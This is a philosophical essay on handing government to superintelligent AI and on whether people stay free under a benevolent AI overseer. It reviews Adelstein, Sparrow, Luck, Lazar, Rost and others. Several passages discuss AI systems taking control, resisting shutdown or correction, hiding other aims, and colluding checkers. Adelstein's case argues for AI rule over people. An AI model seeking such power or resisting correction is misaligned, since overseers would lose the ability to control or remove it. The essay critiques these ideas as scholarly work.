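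Much of Adelstein's case depends on his view that people will do badly by themselves. He argues that every past society made terrible moral mistakes and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He expects that nearly all future minds will be digital and that people may neglect their interests on an enormous scale. He compares three futures. In the best, AIs have found the correct values and act on them. In the second, there are no correct values to find, and AIs act on a fair compromise between reasonable ones. In the third, nobody aims at any particular values, which he thinks will happen if people stay in charge. He guesses that the second future has less than 10% of the value of the first, and the third less than 10% of the value of the second, so human rule would achieve less than 1% of the value of the best future.

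One of his examples shows where such extreme ratios come from. Some philosophers think the best world is the one with the most total welfare, even if each life in it is barely worth living. Others think a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. The ideal world on one view may be nearly worthless, or even bad, on the other, so acting on the wrong view could lose almost all the value that was possible. But if moral theories disagree this much, a compromise between them may also be poor by the standards of each. Adelstein expects everyone to prefer the compromise to human rule, which is plausible only if human rulers neglect most of what the theories agree on.

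### What must be true before the handoff

Adelstein does not want to hand anything important to today's models. He sets six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other aims, either from how they behave when they could get away with something or from studying their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find out what is right, sometimes disagree with people about it, and change their minds for good reasons.
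- No lock-in: they do not try to fix their present values for ever.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable unless they have reason to change them.
- Intelligence: they show immense cognitive superiority before they take most decisions.
- Testing: they do well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise people on high-stakes decisions for a time before making them alone.

The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers and writing benchmarks, but philosophers disagree about the questions on which he thinks most of the future's value depends, so a benchmark would have no agreed answers. The AIs must also hold some views that people reject, and examiners may be unable to tell whether these are discoveries or errors. Viehoff's worry about recognising moral experts fully applies here. In a discussion with Adelstein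 on Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubted that schemes in which AIs evaluate one another would work as well as they need to.

The same problem weakens his argument against letting people keep a veto. He compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Anyone can see who has won a game of chess, so a beginner has good evidence that Carlsen's odd-looking moves are sound. People would have no comparable record of an AI's successes on contested moral questions.

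### The charge of disenfranchisement

If AIs decide most things, people lose their say in how the world goes. Adelstein replies that people already hand power to elected representatives, and that few object to denying children the vote. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions, which is also the usual argument for epistocracy. He also argues that human rule would disenfranchise far more beings. If digital minds come to outnumber people and deserve political rights, letting them vote would be one way to hand over power, and people could stay in control only by refusing them the vote. He thinks even a small chance of protecting billions of minds for every human would outweigh the loss of a human vote.

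This last argument doesn't rely on paternalism, because Adelstein would take decisions away from people mainly for the sake of others. So neither Mill's principle nor an appeal to people's right to run their own lives defeats it. For example, if digital minds can suffer, people have no right to mistreat them.

But protecting someone's interests doesn't require letting them govern. Laws protect children and foreign visitors, who cannot vote, and courts could protect digital minds in the same way. Which minds we count also matters. A mind that would exist anyway and suffer under human rule has a strong claim to protection. But many of the minds in Adelstein's best future would exist only because the AIs had decided to create them, and it is controversial whether never creating a being wrongs it.

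Adelstein also proposes a deal in which people would keep unfettered control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and the AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care mainly about what happens on or near Earth, and distant resources would take a very long time to reach, so both sides could get most of what they want. He accepts that people might still be horrified by what the AIs did further away.

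The deal is the most attractive part of the essay because it leaves people in control of their own lives, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest. Adelstein says elsewhere that a full handoff would require giving AIs control over the legal system. If that included the courts on Earth, people's control of the solar system would not be unfettered, and any AI decision that overrode them for their own good would be hard paternalism in both senses. If it didn't, living people would still make many of the decisions that matter most to them, and the proposal would be much less of a handoff than its title suggests.

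Adelstein wants an early handoff of power to AIs to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He denies that keeping people in charge is obviously safer, since people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On the podcast, he and Moorhouse also considered whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast". Ulysses could rely on his crew to untie him once they had passed the island, but a legal right to take back power works only if the AIs obey it or someone else can enforce it.

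The danger may also come from the people who control the AI. A commenter on Forethought's site objected that companies and states can rewrite an AI's whole character, so whoever controlled a governing AI could capture every institution at once. A reply that appears to be Adelstein's says that AIs under the sway of such interests presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handoffs only to AIs that are. The reply makes clear that he doesn't favour a bad handoff, but it doesn't explain how a virtuous AI would stay virtuous if someone could still alter it. His essay has a better answer. It suggests that governments could require leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan before it takes effect, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them.

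### Ethical overlords

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold think that AIs must be morally better than people to be safe, because people do terrible things to one another and a powerful machine that copied them would do worse. They call the difficulty of telling machines what to aim for the "getting started" problem. Their "destination" problem is that people who rely on AIs as moral guides might give up their autonomy.

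Price and Vold's main example is partiality. People find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers, and a morally better machine might take away people's freedom to favour their own group. If it managed a health service, it could allocate treatment more fairly and efficiently, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. They point out that losing a freedom can be progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour. They still ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", perhaps without noticing the limits on their freedom.

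Only some kinds of partiality deserve protection. A hospital manager who gives a cousin someone else's place in the queue wrongs that person. But most people think a parent may pay for a child's piano lessons instead of a stranger's medicine, although a strict enough moral theory would condemn it. An overseer that enforced such a theory would interfere with nearly every household's spending. Adelstein's deal would prevent this as long as it let ordinary morality govern life near Earth.

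### The case for keeping markets and democracy

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think that the far future needs no superintelligent overseer. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they examine which of the standard arguments for markets and elected government would still hold after the arrival of superintelligence and the settlement of space.

They accept that AI might become very good at combining information, one of the things central planners did badly, but markets also reveal information. A worker may not know how much she values a shorter commute until someone offers her a better-paid job further away. On a stronger view, taken from Hayek, there is no fact for a planner to discover until she faces the prices and chooses. The problem of Thomas and his operation would then extend to the whole economy, and even a superintelligence with perfect records of the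 past would have to let people choose. They add that under ideal conditions a market already reaches a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, so a planner could not improve on it for everyone. They rely on taxes, competition law and similar measures to correct real markets, which fall short of those conditions.

They examine five arguments for democracy:

- Knowledge. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, a large majority vote is more accurate than any one voter. Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument may weaken, because votes add little once individual predictions are very accurate.
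- Public goods. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters and has $1 billion to spend can give each of them $1 million. A leader who needs five million votes could give each voter only $200, so roads and schools are a cheaper way to win support. They see no reason why this should change.
- Commitment. Rich people who fear a revolution may promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the promise may lapse when the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes it credible. If technology puts more destructive weapons within ordinary people's reach, a peaceful way of settling such disputes will be worth more.
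- Error correction. Voters don't need to know the best policy. They only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge.
- Disagreement. Elections, legislatures and rights help people with different values to compromise. Enhanced humans and many kinds of AI may disagree even more widely than people do now.

Goldstein and Salib think error correction may matter more in the future, since there will be more ways to go wrong and a long-lived ruler could entrench a mistake for longer. This is their best argument against Adelstein, because his AIs would have to be right about their own fitness to rule, while a democracy can survive a bad choice of government if it is still able to replace it.

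Error correction has two weaknesses, however. Voters respond best to harms they suffer or can see. They would notice a famine, but they might tolerate the abuse of digital minds for centuries. They might also fail to notice that things were going badly if they got most of their news from the agent in charge.

Goldstein and Salib answer the first problem by including AIs in the system. They expect that AIs with goals of their own will need legal rights and duties, and perhaps votes. But AIs are cheap to copy. If a country of ten million people gave a billion AIs one vote each, the AIs would cast 99% of the votes, and whoever could afford the most computers might buy the election. So the law could deny a vote to AIs that only do what their owners tell them, cap the AIs' total share of votes, or limit how fast they reproduce. Adelstein would object that a cap disenfranchises most of the AI voters.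 Goldstein and Salib compare such measures to the United States Senate and the Bill of Rights, which also limit what a majority can do. They say the right design depends partly on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally.

Goldstein and Salib also consider a superintelligence that does the equivalent of millions of years of moral reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that people reject. Society could force everyone to obey the AI, or let it argue for its conclusions in public with no special power to impose them. They call only the second option liberal, and acknowledge that the AI might struggle to convince anyone. But an AI as persuasive as some present systems might convince people too easily, so this option needs the same safeguards as any other powerful persuader.

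### How good is human rule?

Goldstein and Salib use a hypothetical case to explain why they would not gamble on a perfect society. A small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of achieving half of the greatest possible value. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly achieve 45% of it. On average, the coup would achieve only 10%.

A similar calculation applies to a handoff. Let the best possible future be worth 100, human rule *v*, and a failed handoff *f*. A handoff with a chance *p* of complete success has a higher expected value than human rule when 100*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *v*. The table shows how high *p* must be.

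| Value of human rule | If failure is worth 0 | If failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 45, as in the hypothetical case | 45% | 72.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 1, the upper limit of Adelstein's guess | 1% | 50.5% |

If human rule would achieve as little as Adelstein expects, and a failed handoff would merely waste the future, even a very risky handoff looks worthwhile. But if failure could be as bad as success is good, for example because the AIs fill space with suffering, the handoff needs better than even odds however little human rule achieves. Adelstein's demand for strong evidence of alignment is therefore essential to his case. This comparison also leaves out the option of waiting. Humans could keep control this century and still hand it over in the next, if human rule has not ruined things by then, but they may not be able to reverse a handoff.

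Some politicians worry that people may lose control without deciding to hand it over. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked in the House of Lords what the UK government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable", citing a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that may evade human oversight (Hansard, 2026).

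## Freedom under a benevolent superior

Suppose people hand control to an overseer, or lose control to it, and the overseer treats them well. It gives good advice, sets sensible defaults and lets anyone refuse them. In fifty years it never forbids anything. Whether these people are free depends on whether freedom requires only that nobody interferes with them, or also that nobody has the power to interfere.

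### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Berlin, who defended negative liberty, compared a free choice to a set of doors that must all be open, not just the one a person wants to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives a similar example of a contented slave, who can satisfy all her desires but is still a slave. By Berlin's standard, the people under the overseer are about as free as anyone has ever been.

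Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will but has left them all open. Anyone who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control and thinks it takes away freedom even if the doorkeeper is benevolent. He belongs to a republican tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American and French revolutions, and he defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his 1997 definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

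1. The agent is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

For Pettit, interference includes penalizing an option or misleading people about it, as well as blocking it, so an agent that could manipulate people at will could interfere without removing any options. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The last condition means that domination can extend to some choices and not others. A landlord, for example, may dominate a tenant over housing but not over religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the victim as someone whose fortunes depend on another person's decisions and who has no recourse.

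People can also face interference without domination. In one of Pettit's examples, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key that night and the friend refuses, the friend interferes, but on terms the drinker set and can change. A tax likewise does not dominate citizens who control the government that collects it. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, republican freedom therefore demands both more and less than an absence of interference.

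Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. A poor citizen can do this with a rich one if the law protects her from his whims. A tenant whose landlord may evict her at any moment has reason to flatter him, even if he is kind. The test is imperfect, because someone who does not know that another person has power over her may look him in the eye without fear.

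On Pettit's account, the value of an opt-out depends on whether someone can take it away at will. A court can protect a worker's right to leave the pension plan, but if an overseer could abolish every opt-out and nobody could prevent it, people who opted out would be doing so only with its permission.

### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even with the kindest of owners. His argument runs as follows:

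1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and nothing forces it to respect their interests.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices and defeat any attempt to limit its power.
4. So a superintelligence would dominate people, even if it were friendly.
5. Freedom matters enough to give people a strong reason not to create something that would take it away.
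6. So people have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to a superintelligence.

Premises (1) and (2) are Pettit's. Sparrow takes (3) from writers who worry about superintelligence, and he calls it an article of faith among them. If those writers are wrong and people could reliably switch the machine off, it would not dominate people. The conclusion therefore holds only for a machine that people cannot control.

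One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was in people's interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it when it stopped serving them.

The AI might instead act as a servant that asks people what they want and then does it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he holds that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that a government must justify itself in terms citizens accept and lose its power if it fails to convince them. Citizens' final check is their ability to overthrow it. A superintelligence could listen to everyone with perfect patience, but by (3) nobody could overthrow it.

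The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI built never to want to harm people, which he admits pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He distinguishes a machine that never *will* want to harm people from one that never *could* want to. He thinks the first still dominates people, because it would be able to "eat" them if it wanted to. Only the second would leave them free, and he has doubts about it. A machine with such limits on its desires might not count as an agent, engineers might be unable to impose those limits on a superintelligence, and a fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

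The doubt about agency is weak. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that his readers are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. The other two doubts are serious, but they concern what engineers can achieve. Sparrow has therefore conceded that a superintelligence could in principle leave people free, if its designers could make it unable to act against those people's interests. A strict republican should concede less, because if the machine decided what those interests were, it could still overrule people for their own good, and they would have no control over it.

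Sparrow also applies the test of whether people can look each other in the eye. People could not be a superintelligence's equals, and it would have cameras rather than eyes to look into. He expects them to try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while wondering how it will react. He compares this to the position of many women and employees whom somebody else can harm on a whim. The comparison fits a capricious overseer better than a predictable one. But even under a predictable overseer, people would know that they kept their way of life only because it let them.

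Sparrow allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he would call that prospect a "threat rather than promise". If the only alternative were extinction, for example, people could accept his argument about what they would be giving up and still agree.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck explains why it matters whether Sparrow is right about the best case. If the best possible outcome of a flight were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. Likewise, if life under even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people can reject building one without estimating how likely it is to kill them.

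Luck then applies Sparrow's reasoning to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God's goodness would not help, since Sparrow holds that benevolence is not enough. So anyone Sparrow convinces should also want God not to exist, and Luck expects many people to find that hard to accept. A few would accept it gladly, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who has written that he hopes there is no God.

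Luck examines each of Sparrow's reasons and finds that they all apply to God too. Someone who wants God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves, they grow decadent despite its efforts, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury.

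- In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests. People go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life.
- In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack.

The AI dominates people only in the future where it stops them, and Luck thinks that future is clearly better. He concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while an agent remains able to interfere for the right reasons. Such an agent would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly, because preventing such a small wrong is not worth the loss of freedom.

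Luck draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents inevitably dominate their children. A society could prevent this only by removing parents' ability to misuse their power with impunity, which would sacrifice things that matter more to children, such as adequate care and intimacy. Gheaus therefore calls for the least dominating arrangement that still provides those goods. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults resemble children.

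Gheaus's standard is harder for an overseer to meet than for a parent. Small children need somebody with great power over them to survive, whereas adults already look after themselves and one another. An overseer would have to show that no less dominating arrangement could secure the same benefits, and an adviser that people could dismiss might secure many of them.

The two futures do not support paternalism either. The AI stops people from killing others, as police already do and as Mill's harm principle allows. Luck would need a case in which the AI was right to overrule people who endangered only themselves. Luck also leaves out a third possibility, in which the AI may stop an attack only if a court that people and aliens both control approves.

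The comparison with God fails on the question of how anyone could know that the superior is good. An essay from The Hastings Center takes Plato's question of whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good, and replaces God with an AI. A believer can answer that God and goodness are inseparable, but nobody can say this of a machine that a company trained. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, though he hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

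Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they do not. The second claim is easier to defend, because people who do not understand the superintelligence cannot tell whether it interferes for the right reasons. Understanding it would at least let them tell, but they would still need some way to act on what they knew.

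### A master who will almost certainly never interfere

Some philosophers reject Pettit's account of freedom and defend a negative one. Moen names Ian Carter, who also proposed opacity respect, and Matthew Kramer among them. According to *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), these philosophers are concerned with the risk of interference, while Pettit is also concerned with its mere possibility.

Their version of negative freedom can explain much of what republicans dislike about masters, because it counts the combinations of actions open to a person. Suppose a slave flatters her master and never insults him, and her chance of punishment is only 0.1%. If he would punish an insult 60% of the time, she has only a 40% chance of speaking her mind unpunished. She lacks negative freedom even though she never tests it, and her flattery is a sign of that lack.

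A better test of the two theories is a master who has a 99.9% chance of never interfering, *whatever* the slave does. On the negative view, he takes away almost none of her freedom, and she is freer in that respect than the citizens of a democracy where 1% are wrongfully imprisoned. Republicans find this absurd, since he still owns her. Carter and Kramer can reply that slavery is wrong for other reasons too, such as her lack of legal rights and equal standing, and that a theory of freedom need not account for every wrong.

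Republicans have their own difficulty, because any army could overthrow the government it serves, and a constitution can only make this unlikely. If the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away freedom, nobody has ever been free. Pettit can answer that freedom depends on *why* interference is unlikely, because free people can choose as they wish regardless of what anyone else would prefer. Courts, voters and soldiers who refuse orders may stop a general who plans a coup, whereas only her master's good mood protects the slave.

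This is a good answer, but much of its force comes from probability, since thousands of soldiers are much less likely to lose their goodwill all at once than one man is to lose his. Institutions that let people control the powerful are also valuable on the negative view, because they keep the risk low and give people evidence that it is low. The two theories disagree only where an overseer is reliably safer than any government that people could control. Only a negative theorist should then think that people are freer under the overseer.

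The figure of 99.9% is also less reassuring than it sounds until somebody states what it covers.

| What the 0.1% risk applies to | Chance of at least one interference |
|---|---|
| A whole lifetime | 0.1% |
| Each year, for 50 years | 4.9% |
| Each year, for 700 years | 50% |
| Each of 10,000 choices | over 99.99% |

The last three rows assume a fresh, independent risk each time. If the uncertainty is instead about the overseer's fixed character, the risk does not grow over the years, but everyone shares it. If eight billion people lived under separate masters, each 99.9% reliable, about eight million would suffer interference, and the rest might be able to help them. A single overseer with the same reliability would probably interfere with nobody, but there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance that it would interfere with everybody, leaving nobody to help.

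### Why alignment does not supply authority

If the chance of abuse depends on whether people can check the overseer, they need a way to hold it to account. Much work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to. Lazar argues that alignment alone does not justify giving a system power over people.

He thinks that any exercise of power faces objections based on individual freedom, social equality and people's right to shape their common life. Good results might outweigh these objections, but they cannot fully answer them. Power has to meet three standards:

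- *What*: it serves justified ends.
- *How*: it follows proper procedures. It treats like cases alike, lets people understand and contest decisions, and allows for the removal of those who persistently misuse it.
- *Who*: the people exercising it have the authority to do so.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple designed the system that let phones warn people who had been near an infected person. They decided to protect privacy by keeping the data out of any central database, which made the system less useful to human contact tracers. Lazar objects that this decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

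An aligned superintelligence would meet the *what* standard, but Lazar doubts that it could meet the others, because people would not understand its decisions and would no longer be governing themselves. He concludes that researchers should try to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI rather than perfect its alignment. Like Estlund, he distinguishes being right from having the authority to rule.

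Citizens might answer the *who* question by appointing the overseer themselves for a fixed term and keeping the power to dismiss it. Lazar's case against this arrangement then depends mainly on the *how* standard, and on whether people could really understand, contest and dismiss something so much more capable than they are.

### Rost's six dimensions

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines a superintelligence with authority over a limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that the system sincerely tries to do its job, and he assesses it on six dimensions drawn from political theory and AI safety research.

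| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The agent can justify its power to the people it governs | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself, and others can penalise it | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new theory |
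| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that design might repair |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Structural failure that design might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability rather than from how the system is built. Four of the six dimensions fail this way.

Subsidiarity fails because an agent that is better at everything always has a case for doing more. Legislatures may hand it new tasks one at a time, each by a proper vote. The agent may also exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries between policy areas are also vague. Clear legal limits and an independent body to enforce them might help, though existing versions are weak. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union objected to a proposed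 EU law on strikes, arguing that the matter should be left to member states. The European Commission withdrew the proposal but said it did so because governments didn't support it enough.

Resilience fails because everything depends on one agent. Several superintelligences with different aims, each checking the others, might repair this.

Corrigibility is harder to classify. An agent capable enough to resist shutdown will accept it only if it wants to or if its design prevents it from resisting. Making sure that it wants to is the alignment problem again, and nobody has demonstrated a design that prevents resistance in an agent that capable. Rost adds that the agent might decide for itself to accept correction, because people's trust would help it govern. The Roman Republic relied on something similar when it gave a dictator full powers for up to six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with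 the emergency in sixteen days and resigned. But other Romans could have shamed or punished him if he had stayed in power, and a superintelligence might have no peers who could do the same.

Penalties raise the same problem. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on a state's ability to compel obedience. A fine would do little to deter an agent that can prevent anyone from collecting it.

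### Why the checks fail together

Most institutions pass some of these tests and do badly on others, but each check makes up for weaknesses in the rest. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are stable and appoint somebody else.

Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination lose this independence when the gap in ability becomes extreme. People need to be able to assess the agent for themselves in order to accept its reasons, judge its performance or contest its decisions, so if they cannot assess it, all three checks fail at once.

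If a court, a legislature and an audit office each miss one abuse in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all rely on the same experts, and those experts miss one abuse in ten, then one in ten gets past all three, and adding a fourth body that consults the same experts would not change that.

### Reasons that the governed cannot follow

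Rawls's idea of public reason explains the failure of legitimacy. He held that political power is legitimate only if it rests on constitutional principles that all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials should justify it with reasons citizens can follow. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) applies a similar standard to replacing votes with AI estimates of what the public wants. Legitimacy depends on informed consent, so everyone must be able to see what the rules are, and to see that everyone else can too. People can see how counting votes settles an election, even if a model would describe their wishes more accurately.

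*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats opacity itself as a defect of legitimacy. Even if the system has a reason for a decision, the people affected must understand that reason well enough to judge whether the decision was justified. Rost thinks engineers might solve opacity, which he distinguishes from incomprehensibility, where people could inspect every step of the reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

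His example of mere opacity is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret, but the model was simple. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it, provided they received warnings about its limits. An expert could have explained the method to a defendant if the developer had published it, but publication would not help if a superintelligence reasoned in ways no human mind could follow.

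Rost expects this to be the normal case, since an agent restricted to reasons that people could understand would lose the advantage that made it worth appointing. This conclusion is hasty, because finding a good answer is often much harder than checking it, as with a crossword. A superintelligence might search millions of possible treaties and propose one whose merits an ordinary diplomat could see. The law could forbid it to act on any proposal it could not explain. People would then lose the benefit of its least comprehensible ideas but keep their ability to refuse them.

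### Must governors and governed have comparable minds?

Rost's central claim is that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly similar minds. Most of them do assume this, but it is less clear that government depends on the similarity.

People can judge some results without following the reasoning behind them, and Raz's account of authority relies on this. Rost replies that a superintelligence could influence the measures by which people judge it, and might be the only agent able to tell whether those measures captured what people valued. His reply is strong for results such as national wellbeing, which depends on what statisticians decide to count. It is weaker for obvious harms such as famine, as long as people do not depend on the agent for their news.

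The protection of people who cannot judge their guardians also suggests that the guardian should perhaps be compared with whoever checks the guardian, not with the person under care. A patient with severe dementia cannot assess the relative who manages her money, but a court can, because the judge is about as capable as the relative. She needs somebody who can understand her guardian and is willing to act for her. If the guardian were a superintelligence, that somebody might have to be another superintelligence. Rost accepts that his analysis assumes a single agent and that several agents checking one another could change the results for both non-domination and resilience. People would then depend on the checkers, and would be safe only if the checkers did not collude and some of them cared about people's interests.

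Rost also considers the objection that he fixed the result in advance by applying tests from democratic theory to an agent he defines as beyond human understanding. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests, so the tests do not rule out everything. But he also holds that failing any one dimension makes a proposal inadequate, while admitting that no existing institution meets all six perfectly. By that rule the European Union might be inadequate too, since he reports evidence that it partly fails on non-domination. A fairer test would compare the overseer with the governments people could have instead. The overseer would still do badly on corrigibility, because voters can remove a poor government after a few years, and nobody has shown how they could remove a superintelligence that resisted removal.
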